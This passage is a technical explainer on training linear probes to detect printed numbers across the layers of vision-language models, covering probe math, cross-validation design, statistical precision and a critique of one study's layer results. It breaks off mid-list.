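# Linear probing for printed text across the layers of vision-language models

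## What does a linear probe measure in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt as input and produces text. Many of these models can transcribe words and numbers in a photograph, a skill called optical character recognition (OCR). In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) attribute this skill to training on web-scale data and say the mechanism inside the models is poorly understood.

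Linear probing is one of the simplest ways to examine a model's internal computations. A researcher records the model's vectors at each layer, then trains a small classifier on one layer's vectors at a time. If the classifier can identify the number shown in an image, that layer's vectors contain the number in a form that is easy to extract. How much this result means depends on what the vectors are, so it helps to follow one image through a model.

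### From pixels to the last token

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) tests whether a number printed on an image shifts the score that a model gives the image. The images are street photographs, 2048 by 2048 pixels, with text such as "Rate this image as 8/10" printed on them. The prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 for visual appeal. The study also probed five models for the printed number.

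One of the five models is Google's Gemma 3 4B. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it takes images of 896 by 896 pixels and divides them into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide. At that image size, Shalankin's 100-pixel type shrinks to about 44 pixels, so the 8 is two or three patches tall and no single patch holds the whole digit.

The patches first go to the vision encoder, a network that turns them into vectors. The encoder mixes information between patches, so a vector that starts out describing one stroke of the 8 can end up describing the strokes around it too. A projector, usually a network of one or two layers, then converts the vectors to the width the language model uses. Many designs also reduce the number of vectors before they reach the language model. Gemma 3 pools its 4,096 vectors into 256, and Qwen3-VL merges each 2-by-2 group into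 one, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, each one is a list of 2,560 numbers that represents a region of the picture.

The language model receives a single sequence of image tokens followed by a vector for each piece of the written prompt. It passes this sequence through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3 4B). A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

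Each block changes the hidden states in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes weights over other positions, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their hidden states, and adds the result to that position's hidden state. Then a feed-forward network processes each position's hidden state separately and adds its output to that hidden state. After the last block, the model produces the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the last input token.

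Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This matters for probing because the image tokens precede the question, so their hidden states contain only what the image supplies, at every layer, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Unused* (2026). Information flows from the image tokens to the question and the answer, but *What's in the Image?* (2024) stresses that it cannot flow back.

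The mask also applies among the image tokens, which enter in reading order, left to right and top to bottom, so each image token can draw only on the ones before it. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) examines this asymmetry. In our photograph, a token from the sky above the printed line cannot receive information about the 8 inside the language model, but it may already contain some from the vision encoder, which has no such mask.

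Gemma 3 relaxes the rule by letting image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as Google's *Gemma explained* mentions. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model that removes the mask across both the image and the prompt, so its image tokens can change with the question.

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a model returns one set of hidden states for the input to the first block and one for the output of each block. If layers are numbered this way, L0 is the input to the first block, L1 is the output of that block, and a model with 36 blocks has 37 numbered layers. This probably explains why Steinberg and Gal count 36 layers in Qwen3-VL-4B while Shalankin counts 37. It does not explain why Shalankin lists 36 layers for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 blocks and so should have 35 numbered layers.

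### Models that add the image more than once

In Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5, the image enters the language model once, at L0. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the image tokens after each of the first three blocks. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, but the image tokens at L3 can contain image features that were not there at L0.

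How much the later additions matter depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the entry points conflicting versions of the same photograph, with an object red in one and blue in the other, and had the model name the object's color. In Qwen3-VL-8B, recoloring the object only at the main input changed 81 of 124 answers, while recoloring it only in the later additions changed none. In the original DeepStack model, whose later additions carry a higher-resolution view of the picture, recoloring the object only at the main input changed 6 of 128 answers, while recoloring it only in the later additions changed 80.

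Their test on short text is closer to our example. When they lowered the resolution at all entry points, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 100% to 50%, and restoring the sharp version in only the later additions recovered none of the loss. This suggests that the model relies mostly on the main input for text. The later additions can still affect its answers in other tasks. In a task about the direction of stripes, conflicting later features switched 20% of the same model's answers when the main input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred.

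In Qwen3-VL, new image features entering the model may explain a rise in probe accuracy between L0 and L3, but not after L3.

Other designs supply the image vectors to the layers through separate connections instead of placing them in the sequence. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model under identical conditions, and the models with image tokens in the sequence did much better on OCR. They attribute the gap to attention among image tokens, which can bring together characters that span several patches. They also found that image tokens in the sequence change smoothly from layer to layer, with the largest changes in the later layers.

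### The probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost monotonically, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer measured. The method later became widespread in language research, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its uses and shortcomings there.

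Write h for the hidden state at some layer and position. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, and training sets both. Shalankin's images carry one of six numbers (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10), and h has 2,560 entries, so W has six rows of 2,560 weights and b has six entries. That makes 15,366 trainable values, tiny next to the four billion or so of the model. Each row of W yields a score for one of the six numbers. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities, and the probe's prediction is the number with the highest one. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the correct number. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

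The boundary between any two predictions is flat. The probe is undecided between 8 and 2 exactly where

(w₈ − w₂)·h + (b₈ − b₂) = 0

with w₈ and w₂ the rows of W for those numbers. In two dimensions this equation describes a straight line, and in 2,560 dimensions a hyperplane. Linear separability is the property that boundaries of this kind can divide the hidden states of the different classes.

The baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance, the accuracy of guessing, which is 16.7% for six equally common numbers. The accuracy that matters is on held-out images, which the probe was not trained on, because perfect accuracy on the training images may be meaningless. In 2,560 dimensions, flat boundaries can correctly separate 2,561 points in general position even if their labels are random.

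### Why accuracy can rise with depth

A linear probe can do better at a deeper layer even though the later layers of a model can't add information about the image. Once the image has entered the model, each layer computes its hidden states only from those of the layer before, so the data processing inequality applies: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The probe can still improve because a deeper layer can hold the information in a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside the raw bytes of the file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture.

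A small invented example shows how this works for a digit. Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries, x and y, and that the image shows either a 0 or an 8, in print that may be lighter or darker than its background. Let x be +1 for light print and −1 for dark print. Let y be +1 if the center of the digit is bright and −1 if it is dark. An 8 has ink at its center and a 0 does not, which gives four cases:

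| Digit | Print | x | y | \|x + y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | light | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 8 | dark | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | light | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | dark | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The pair (x, y) determines the digit, but the two 8s sit at opposite corners of a square and the two 0s at the other corners, so no straight line separates the 8s from the 0s. If the four cases are equally common, training leaves the probe with zero weights and a probability of 50% for each digit, which is chance. If the next layer computes |x + y|, which a feed-forward network can easily do, every 8 gets the value 2 and every 0 gets the value 0, and a threshold at 1 separates them perfectly. The probe's accuracy rises from chance to 100%, although the layer has added no information about the image.

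Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formally measure this difference. They choose a family of permitted predictors and define usable information as the drop in the lowest achievable loss when the predictor receives the input. This equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function, and captures what a linear probe can extract if it contains only linear classifiers. In the example, (x, y) holds one bit of mutual information about the digit but zero bits of linearly usable information. Xu and colleagues compare processing that increases usable information to decryption, which makes a message useful without adding to its content, and they present their measure as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes the word "violate", arguing that the processing creates no new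 information. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality concerns mutual information and still holds for it.

A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) explain that when they describe visual information as absent from part of a model, they mean only that it is not linearly encoded there.

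Something similar seems to happen in real models. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, probed for the identity of objects in grayscale photographs, with 708 classes. In the model mPLUG-Owl, accuracy was low at the vision encoder and much higher right after the projector, whose only input is the encoder's output. Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as "reformatting rather than removal". However, their encoder probes used the average over all patches, while the projector works from the individual patches. Some of the recovered information may have been linearly decodable from single patches but lost in the average.

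Accuracy can also rise because more of the information has reached the position that the probe uses. The last token is the clearest case. At L0 its hidden state is just the vector for the final piece of the prompt, which is identical for every photograph, so a probe there must perform at chance even if the image tokens already encode the 8 in perfectly separable form. Attention can then carry the number to the last token, either directly or through the question's tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traces such routes by blocking attention between chosen positions. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits the whole sequence of hidden states, because a single position can gain information that others already had.

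Results from different positions can therefore look contradictory. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained two-class probes on the average of the image tokens, the average of the question's tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token. One task showed a word such as "Spencerian" and asked whether the text was "Spencerlan". Across most models and tasks, the image-token probe stayed near chance (50%), while the last token usually gave the best accuracy. The image tokens may still have held the text. The correct answer also depended on the question, which the image tokens could not attend to because it came later in the sequence. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that averaging may have diluted the signal. A probe for the number in our photograph avoids the first problem because the 8 is a property of the image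 alone. The position that supplied the hidden states still matters a good deal, though, and Shalankin does not specify it.

Suppose a probe for the printed number fails at L3 and succeeds at L7. Between those layers, the model may have made the digit's shape linearly separable, or attention may have moved already separable information about the digit to the probed position. It is therefore unclear what the difference between layers shows about reading.

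## How is a text probe trained at each layer?

A classifier with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of labels, so in a probing study, researchers take the most care in preparing the images and splitting them into training and test sets. Shalankin's procedure has six steps.

1. Collect photographs. Shalankin used 700 street images from 14 cities, an average of 50 per city.
2. Print each number on its own copy of every photograph. Shalankin calls the numbers anchors, after the bias in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. With six anchors, 700 photographs become 4,200 images. The 100-pixel type appears at a random location.
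3. Run every image through the frozen model and save one vector of 2,560 entries at every layer. For a model with 37 numbered layers this gives 155,400 vectors, about 1.6 GB at four bytes per entry. All the probes train on these saved vectors, so the model has to process each image only once.
4. Divide the photographs into five groups, called folds, with a similar mix of cities in each. All six versions of a photograph go into the same fold. A fold then has 140 photographs and 840 images.
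5. For one layer, train a six-class logistic regression on four folds (3,360 images) and test it on the fifth. Do this five times, with a different test fold each time, so that every image receives one prediction from a probe that never trained on it. The layer's accuracy is the share of the 4,200 predictions that are correct.
6. Repeat step 5 for every layer and plot accuracy against layer number. With 37 layers and five folds, that takes 185 probes for one model.

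Because every photograph appears with every anchor, nothing in the scene can predict the number. Theodoridis and colleagues achieved the same kind of control with a driving simulator, rendering one street with and without a pedestrian and changing nothing else. Here, each anchor also appears on the same number of images, which keeps the baseline at 16.7%. The ten colors in the data of Chen and colleagues are less balanced. White is the typical color of 99 of the 708 objects, so always answering "white" scores 14.0% instead of 10%.

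Print size probably affects probe results. Theodoridis and colleagues repeated their probes with the object at distances from 5 to 50 meters, and accuracy fell as the object took up less of the image. At 30 meters, a traffic barrel covered 34 by 43 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide. Shalankin used a single type size, so the layer at which a probe succeeds could differ for smaller print.

### Why the versions of a photograph stay together

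If a researcher split the 4,200 images into five folds at random, ignoring which photograph each came from, the training set would contain, on average, four of the five other versions of a test image's photograph.

In many studies, this kind of leakage inflates accuracy. Chen and colleagues probed for the typical color of objects in grayscale photographs and had up to five photographs of each object, all with the same label. A probe trained on four photographs of bananas could label the fifth correctly by recognizing a banana, even if the hidden states had no general signal for yellow. They therefore kept all the photographs of each object in the same fold.

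In Shalankin's data, the siblings all have different labels, which can push a probe's accuracy below chance. If a layer's hidden states describe the scene in detail but contain nothing about the number, the six versions of a photograph have identical hidden states. That leaves only 700 distinct points, and in 2,560 dimensions a linear probe can normally assign any scores to each of them. Suppose the versions with 0, 2, 4 and 6 are in the training set, and those with 8 and 10 are in the test set. The training loss is lowest when the probe gives this photograph a probability of 25% for each of the four training numbers and 0% for 8 and 10, so it gets both test images wrong. Without regularization, the probe would score close to 0% at this layer, far below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

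At a layer that does encode the number, leakage can instead raise the probe's test accuracy. As a rough model, a hidden state there is the sum of a contribution from the scene and one from the number. The scene's contribution shifts the six scores by different amounts in different photographs, which adds noise to the probe's prediction of the number. Training on the siblings lets the probe learn these shifts for the photographs in the test set. It can't learn them for new photographs, where the accuracy is supposed to measure its performance.

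Balancing the folds by city keeps any one fold from having an unusual share of, say, dark or cluttered streets. It also means that every city in the test set appears in the training set, so the accuracy applies to new photographs of the same cities. Theodoridis and colleagues used a harder test for most of their concepts, training on eight simulated towns, tuning on a ninth and testing on a tenth. The city probably matters little for a printed digit, but holding out whole cities would be an easy way to check.

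### Why only held-out accuracy is evidence

A probe has 15,366 trainable values and is trained on 3,360 images, so it has more than four values per image. Flat boundaries can separate up to 2,561 points under any labeling. The training set is somewhat larger, so they can't separate every labeling of it, but Cover's counting theorem shows that they can separate almost all of them.

Take p points in N dimensions and sort them into two groups in every possible way, which gives 2^p labelings. The theorem gives the number of labelings that a hyperplane through the origin separates perfectly:

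C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p−1, 0) + B(p−1, 1) + … + B(p−1, N−1)]

Here B(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in general position, meaning any N of them are linearly independent. A probe has a bias, so its boundary does not have to pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to each hidden state turns the bias into one more weight, so N is 2,561.

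The proof, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, presents it, adds one point at a time. Consider a labeling of the first p points that some hyperplane separates. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labeling yields two separable labelings. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so exactly C(p, N−1) of the old labelings yield two. This gives

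C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and applying the rule repeatedly produces the sum above.

The four corners of a square are a simple test of the formula. With the bias, N is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labelings out of 16. The other two group opposite corners together, as the 8s and 0s do in the invented example above.

The share of labelings that are separable is C(p, N) divided by 2^p, which equals the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. For the probe, that means at most 2,560 heads in 3,359 tosses. The expected number is about 1,680, with a standard deviation of 29, so 2,560 is 30 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one labeling in 10^213 is not separable. A researcher who shuffled the labels at random could therefore expect the probe to fit the training images perfectly.

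*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) defined the capacity of a linear classifier as two points per weight, because exactly half of the possible labelings are separable when there are twice as many points as weights. For Shalankin's probe, the capacity is 5,122 points, which is more than the total number of images. Kawasaki and colleagues trained most of their two-class probes on 100,000 examples. For LLaVA-NeXT 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 entries, that is almost ten times the capacity, so a perfect fit to random labels would be practically impossible.

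The theorem counts splits into two groups, so it applies directly to a probe that separates 0, 2 and 4 from 6, 8 and 10. A six-way probe has a harder task, but it can still fit any labels, even random ones, on 2,561 of the 3,360 images, so its training accuracy can always reach at least 76%. The assumption that the vectors are in general position is also an idealization. Six versions of one photograph may have very similar hidden states, and the vectors may lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions, which would make random labels harder to fit.

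Cover also calls a new point ambiguous if some perfect separators put it in one group and some put it in the other. He showed that, with random labels, the share of separable labelings that leave a new point ambiguous is C(p, N−1) / C(p, N). With 3,360 images and N = 2,561, this share differs from 1 by less than 10^−212. A perfect fit to the training images therefore barely constrains the prediction for the next image.

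By design, this calculation leaves out what Cover calls "bunching according to category". If the hidden states of images with an 8 lie close together and away from those of other images, a boundary that fits the training images will also tend to classify new ones correctly. Held-out accuracy measures whether the hidden states have this kind of structure.

### Regularization and feature scaling

Separable training data also cause a practical problem, because no finite weights minimize the loss. If a set of weights and biases classifies every training image correctly, doubling them all raises the probability of every correct answer and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, and it approaches zero without reaching it.

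The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned λ separately for each layer of six language models, using two-class text datasets. Accuracy averaged over layers was 3.5 percentage points higher than with one preset λ. A preset λ can therefore leave accuracy below what a probe could reach, and if the shortfall varies between layers, it will change the shape of the accuracy curve.

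Researchers often standardize the hidden states by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some entries vary far more than others, and an entry that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect, which the penalty on large weights discourages. Theodoridis and colleagues standardized because the variances differed substantially between layers, which could make the layers hard to compare. Standardizing does not change whether the classes are linearly separable, because a probe with a bias can undo it exactly by adjusting its weights and bias.

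Only the training images should be used to compute the means and standard deviations and to choose λ. Otherwise, information about the test images will leak into the probe. The listing below combines Shalankin's folds with these precautions.

```
H[layer] : saved vectors, 4,200 rows x 2,560 columns
y        : printed number for each image

folds = divide the 700 photographs into 5 groups, balanced by city

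for each layer:
    correct = 0
    for each fold:
        test  = all six versions of the photographs in this fold
        train = all other images
        m, s  = column means and standard deviations of H[layer][train]
        replace any zero in s with 1
        X     = (H[layer] - m) / s
        lam   = penalty that does best on a validation part of train
                (again with whole photographs kept together)
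        probe = six-class logistic regression on X[train], y[train], lam
        correct += number of test images that probe classifies correctly
    accuracy[layer] = correct / 4200
```

### How precise is the accuracy?

Shalankin defines the breakthrough layer as the first layer at which accuracy exceeds 95%, so the sampling error near 95% matters. If all 4,200 predictions were independent, the standard error would be

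√(0.95 × 0.05 / 4,200) = 0.0034

or 0.34 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 94.3% to 95.7%.

Predictions for different versions of the same photograph are probably not independent. A cluttered shop front that makes the 8 hard to decode may do the same to the 6, at least when both appear in the same place. Let ρ be the average correlation between the outcomes (right or wrong) for two versions of one photograph. With six versions, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + 5ρ times what it would be if the predictions were independent, which is equivalent to having fewer predictions.

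| ρ | Effective number of predictions | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,200 | 0.34 | 94.3% to 95.7% |
| 0.2 | 2,100 | 0.48 | 94.1% to 95.9% |
| 1 | 700 | 0.82 | 93.4% to 96.6% |

The last row is the extreme case, in which the probe gets either all six versions of a photograph right or all six wrong. Because the print changes position, the true ρ is probably closer to the values near the top of the table. A researcher can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole photographs, each with its six predictions, and recomputing the accuracy many times.

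The simple formula is unreliable near 100%, because it gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Theodoridis and colleagues used its lower bound for their probes, which had only 50 test images per class. For a perfect score on n independent predictions, the lower bound is n / (n + 1.96²), which is 99.9% for 4,200 predictions, 99.5% for 700, and 96.3% for the 100 test images in one of their two-class tasks. They also trained each probe ten times, and the accuracies had an average standard deviation of 0.02. This measures variation from training but not the error from having few test images, because all ten probes were tested on the same images.

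Two layers can be compared more precisely than the table suggests, because both layers' probes classify the same images. Suppose the deeper layer's probe is right on 60 images that the earlier layer's probe gets wrong, and wrong on 18 that the earlier one gets right. The deeper layer's probe is then right on 42 more of the 4,200 images, a difference of 1 percentage point. Only the 78 images on which the probes disagree contribute to the standard error of that difference, which is about 0.2 points if the images are independent. If each probe were tested on a separate set of 4,200 images, the standard error would be nearly 0.5 points.

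### Which token position?

Step 3 doesn't specify which vector to save. In Gemma 3 4B, saving all 256 image tokens at 35 numbered layers would take about 385 GB for 4,200 images, compared with 1.5 GB for one vector per layer. Theodoridis and colleagues rejected saving all the tokens because they lacked the storage. A probe on all 256 tokens joined into one vector would also have 3.9 million weights, and it would have to learn what an 8 looks like separately at each place the print can appear. Most studies therefore use either the average of the image tokens or the last token.

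Averaging makes the location irrelevant, but it can make a small piece of text hard to detect. Each image token in Gemma 3 4B corresponds to a square of about 128 by 128 pixels in Shalankin's photographs, so a single digit falls within one to four of the 256 squares. If only one token encodes the digit, and changing the digit moves that token by δ in some direction, the average moves by δ/256. The probe could use larger weights to make up for the smaller shift, but they would also amplify variation from the rest of the picture. If each token varies independently between photographs with standard deviation σ in that direction, the average has standard deviation σ/16. Averaging therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 16, from δ/σ to δ/(16σ). In practice the drop may be smaller because the vision encoder may spread the digit over more tokens, although neighboring tokens also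 tend to vary together, which adds noise to the average.

Averaging can also erase information that depends on position. Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes to tell which of a truck's two blinkers was on. Throughout the vision encoder, probes on the average of all patches did little better than chance. They also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both averages. With the truck 5 meters away, accuracy reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. A low score on averaged tokens is therefore weak evidence that the tokens lack the information.

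The last token avoids these problems. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) probed it at every layer for the breed of a dog. They paired every training image with the same question, whether the image showed an animal, so that the probe couldn't learn the breed from the wording. With the text fixed, the probe's accuracy starts at chance and rises at the layers where information from the image reaches the last token.

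The wording of the question still affects the result. When Yu and Lee replaced "show" with "feature" in the question and tested the trained probes again, accuracy at layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5 fell by about 40%. An accuracy curve measured at the last token is therefore specific to the prompt, even for a property like dog breed that depends only on the image.

Shalankin does not state which position the probes used, but another analysis in the study offers indirect evidence. It compares the hidden states of the same photograph with and without a printed anchor, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For MiniCPM-V-4, the similarity at L0 is −0.14. If L0 is the input to the first block, that analysis did not use the last token, because the last token's vector at L0 would be identical with and without the anchor and the similarity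 would be exactly 1. The results for the other four models are consistent with this, since none reaches a similarity of 0.95 at L0, unless the search for that threshold began at L1.

The cosine similarity of −0.14 is also hard to explain if the vectors are averages over the image tokens. When two vectors have a negative cosine similarity, their difference is longer than either of them, so one line of print would have to change the average by more than the average's own length. That seems unlikely for print that covers a few percent of the picture.

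The probes may have used a different position from the similarity analysis. Their accuracy starts at about chance, as it would with the last token, although a heavily diluted average could start there too. The exact accuracy at L0 could help settle this, because any accuracy other than 700 out of 4,200 would rule out the last token. If the probes used the last token, all 4,200 vectors at L0 are the same, so each probe gives the same answer for every image in its test fold. Every photograph in the fold appears once with each anchor, so exactly one-sixth of those answers are correct.

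## At which layers does the printed number become separable?

In all five models that Shalankin probed, accuracy passes 98% within the first 36% of the language model's blocks. For each model, the table shows the breakthrough layer (the first above 95%), the first layer at 99%, and the saturation layer, where accuracy stops rising appreciably. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of blocks, so 1.00 is the output of the last block.

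| Model | Blocks | Breakthrough | First at 99% | Saturation | Maximum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 32 | L4 (93.8%), depth 0.13 | L7 (99.71%), depth 0.22 | L12, depth 0.38 | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | L6 (99.0%), depth 0.14 | L6 (99.0%), depth 0.14 | L12, depth 0.29 | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | L7 (98.5%), depth 0.19 | L11 (99.17%), depth 0.31 | L14, depth 0.39 | 100.0% |
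| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | L8 (99.8%), depth 0.25 | L8 (99.8%), depth 0.25 | L12, depth 0.38 | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | L12 (98.3%), depth 0.35 | L12 (98.3%), depth 0.35 | L34, depth 1.00 | 99.95% |

The layers and accuracies come from Shalankin. Two entries contradict their column headings. The accuracy listed for MiniCPM-V-4's breakthrough is below 95%, and the layer listed as Gemma 3 4B's first at 99% has an accuracy of 98.3%.

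The block counts are one lower than Shalankin's layer counts, except for Gemma 3 4B. The developers' model cards confirm the counts of 42 for Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 E4B and 32 for Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen group. Gemma 3 4B has 34 blocks, so its saturation layer is the last one.

### The jump at L4

Shalankin describes every accuracy curve as S-shaped. Accuracy starts at the 16.7% expected from guessing, climbs steeply, and then levels off near 100%. In Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, the largest single-layer gain comes at L4, where accuracy rises by 34 to 36 percentage points. MiniCPM-V-4 goes from roughly 59% at L3 to 93.8% at L4.

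An S-shaped curve does not prove that anything abrupt happens in the model. Accuracy has a floor near chance and a ceiling at 100%, so even a signal that grows at a constant rate can produce an S. Suppose the probe's score for the correct number exceeds its other five scores by d on average, and each of the six scores also varies independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The probe is right when the correct score beats all the others, which has the probability

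accuracy = ∫ φ(t − d) Φ(t)⁵ dt

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 44.9% | 75.8% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

If d grew by 1 at every layer, accuracy would rise by 28, 31, 18 and 5 points over the first four layers. Accuracy would appear on a plot to emerge suddenly and then saturate.

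MiniCPM-V-4's jump is sharper than that. Solving the formula for d gives about 1.4 at L3, 3.0 at L4 and 4.6 at L7. The signal grows by 1.6 at L4, compared with about 0.5 per layer before L4 and from L5 to L7. This suggests that the L4 step is about three times the size of its neighbors, though the estimate is rough because the probe's errors are not spread evenly over the wrong numbers.

DeepStack could explain the jump at L4 in Qwen3-VL-4B, because it adds new image features after each of the first three blocks. If Shalankin's code saved each block's output before the addition, the third set of features would first appear in the vectors at L4. However, MiniCPM-V-4 jumps at the same layer without DeepStack. Du and colleagues also found that the later additions had almost no influence on Qwen3-VL-4B's answers about color, as in the 8B model. But a probe can detect features that the model never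 uses in its answers, so DeepStack could still contribute to the jump.

Qwen3-VL-4B shows a second abrupt change, at L7. The cosine similarity between hidden states of a photograph with and without the print rises to 0.87 at L6, falls to 0.099 at L7, and recovers to 0.851 by L35. Shalankin points out that the fall coincides with the breakthrough layer. But the probe's largest gain comes three layers earlier, so the two changes may have different causes. Cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a few entries with large values. If the hidden state for only one version of the photograph had such an entry, the similarity could fall sharply even if the other entries barely changed.

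### How reliable are the landmarks?

It is easier to judge the landmarks after converting accuracies to errors. Some published figures have only one decimal place, which leaves a range.

| Accuracy | Errors out of 4,200 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 1 | Gemma 4 E4B, L12 |
| 99.95% | 2 | Gemma 3 4B, L34 |
| 99.8% | 7 to 10 | Qwen3.5-4B, L8 |
| 99.71% | 12 | MiniCPM-V-4, L7 |
| 99.17% | 35 | Qwen3-VL-4B, L11 |
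| 99.0% | 40 to 44 | Gemma 4 E4B, L6 |
| 98.5% | 61 to 65 | Qwen3-VL-4B, L7 |
| 98.3% | 70 to 73 | Gemma 3 4B, L12 |
| 93.8% | 259 to 262 | MiniCPM-V-4, L4 |

To pass 95%, a probe must make fewer than 210 errors. At L4, the probe on MiniCPM-V-4 makes about 50 too many, and sampling error probably does not account for them. If the correlation between versions of the same photograph is 0.2, the 95% interval for the probe's accuracy is 92.8% to 94.8%. The interval would include 95% if the correlation were above about 0.34. According to the published accuracies, the probe first passes 95% at L5, L6 or L7. Shalankin inconsistently gives L4 as the lowest breakthrough layer but calls Gemma 4 E4B's breakthrough at L6 the earliest.

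For Gemma 3 4B, the first layer at 99% could be anywhere from L13 to L34.

Saturation is harder to interpret because Shalankin gives no formula for it. For Gemma 4 E4B, the table puts saturation at L12, but a figure caption puts it at L6. In every row of the table, accuracy at the saturation layer equals the model's maximum, so saturation may mean the first layer that reaches that maximum. The caption's L6 would fit a different rule, the first layer at 99%.

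If the saturation layer is the one with the highest accuracy, one or two images can decide which layer that is. Suppose Gemma 3 4B's probes made three errors at L15 and two at L34. The saturation layer would be L34, although the curve had been flat for 19 layers. Even if all 22 layers from L13 to L34 had the same underlying accuracy, one of them would have the fewest errors by luck. The published figures don't show whether this happened, because they include no accuracy between L12 and L34. The reported saturation layers range from L12 to L34 only because of Gemma 3 4B. The other four models saturate between L12 and L14.

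In an exact paired test, if two layers' probes disagree on n images and one probe is right on all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 0.063 for five images and 0.031 for six. A layer with five errors is therefore statistically indistinguishable from a perfect one at the usual 5% level. Even the difference between Gemma's 99.95% and the other models' 100.0% is doubtful, because 100.0% could include up to two errors if Shalankin rounded it to one decimal place.

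### Does the ranking of models survive a different threshold?

The published accuracies limit where each model can pass 90%, 95% and 99%.

| Model | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | L4 | L5 to L7 | L7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | L6 or earlier | L6 | L6 to L12 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | L4 to L7 | L7 | L11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | L8 or earlier | L8 | L8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | L12 or earlier | L12 | L13 to L34 |

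At the 90% accuracy threshold, the models can't be ranked because only MiniCPM-V-4 has a definite layer. At 95%, MiniCPM-V-4 could be first alone or tied with either Gemma 4 E4B or Qwen3-VL-4B. At 99%, Qwen3-VL-4B drops behind Qwen3.5-4B because it needs four more layers to cut its errors from about 63 to 35. Gemma 4 E4B probably leads at 99%, which allows at most 42 errors, but its L6 accuracy is so close to that threshold that rounding matters.

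Gemma 3 4B ranks last at both the 95% and 99% thresholds, and no other model keeps the same rank at both. Dividing the layer number by the model's number of blocks also affects the ranking. By this measure, Gemma 4 E4B ranks first at 95% wherever MiniCPM-V-4 crosses the threshold, because L6 of 42 is proportionally shallower than L5 of 32.

A better rule would report an uncertainty range for the layer itself:

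1. Save the prediction for every image at every layer.
2. Draw 700 photographs at random with replacement, keep each one's six versions together, and recompute the accuracy of every layer.
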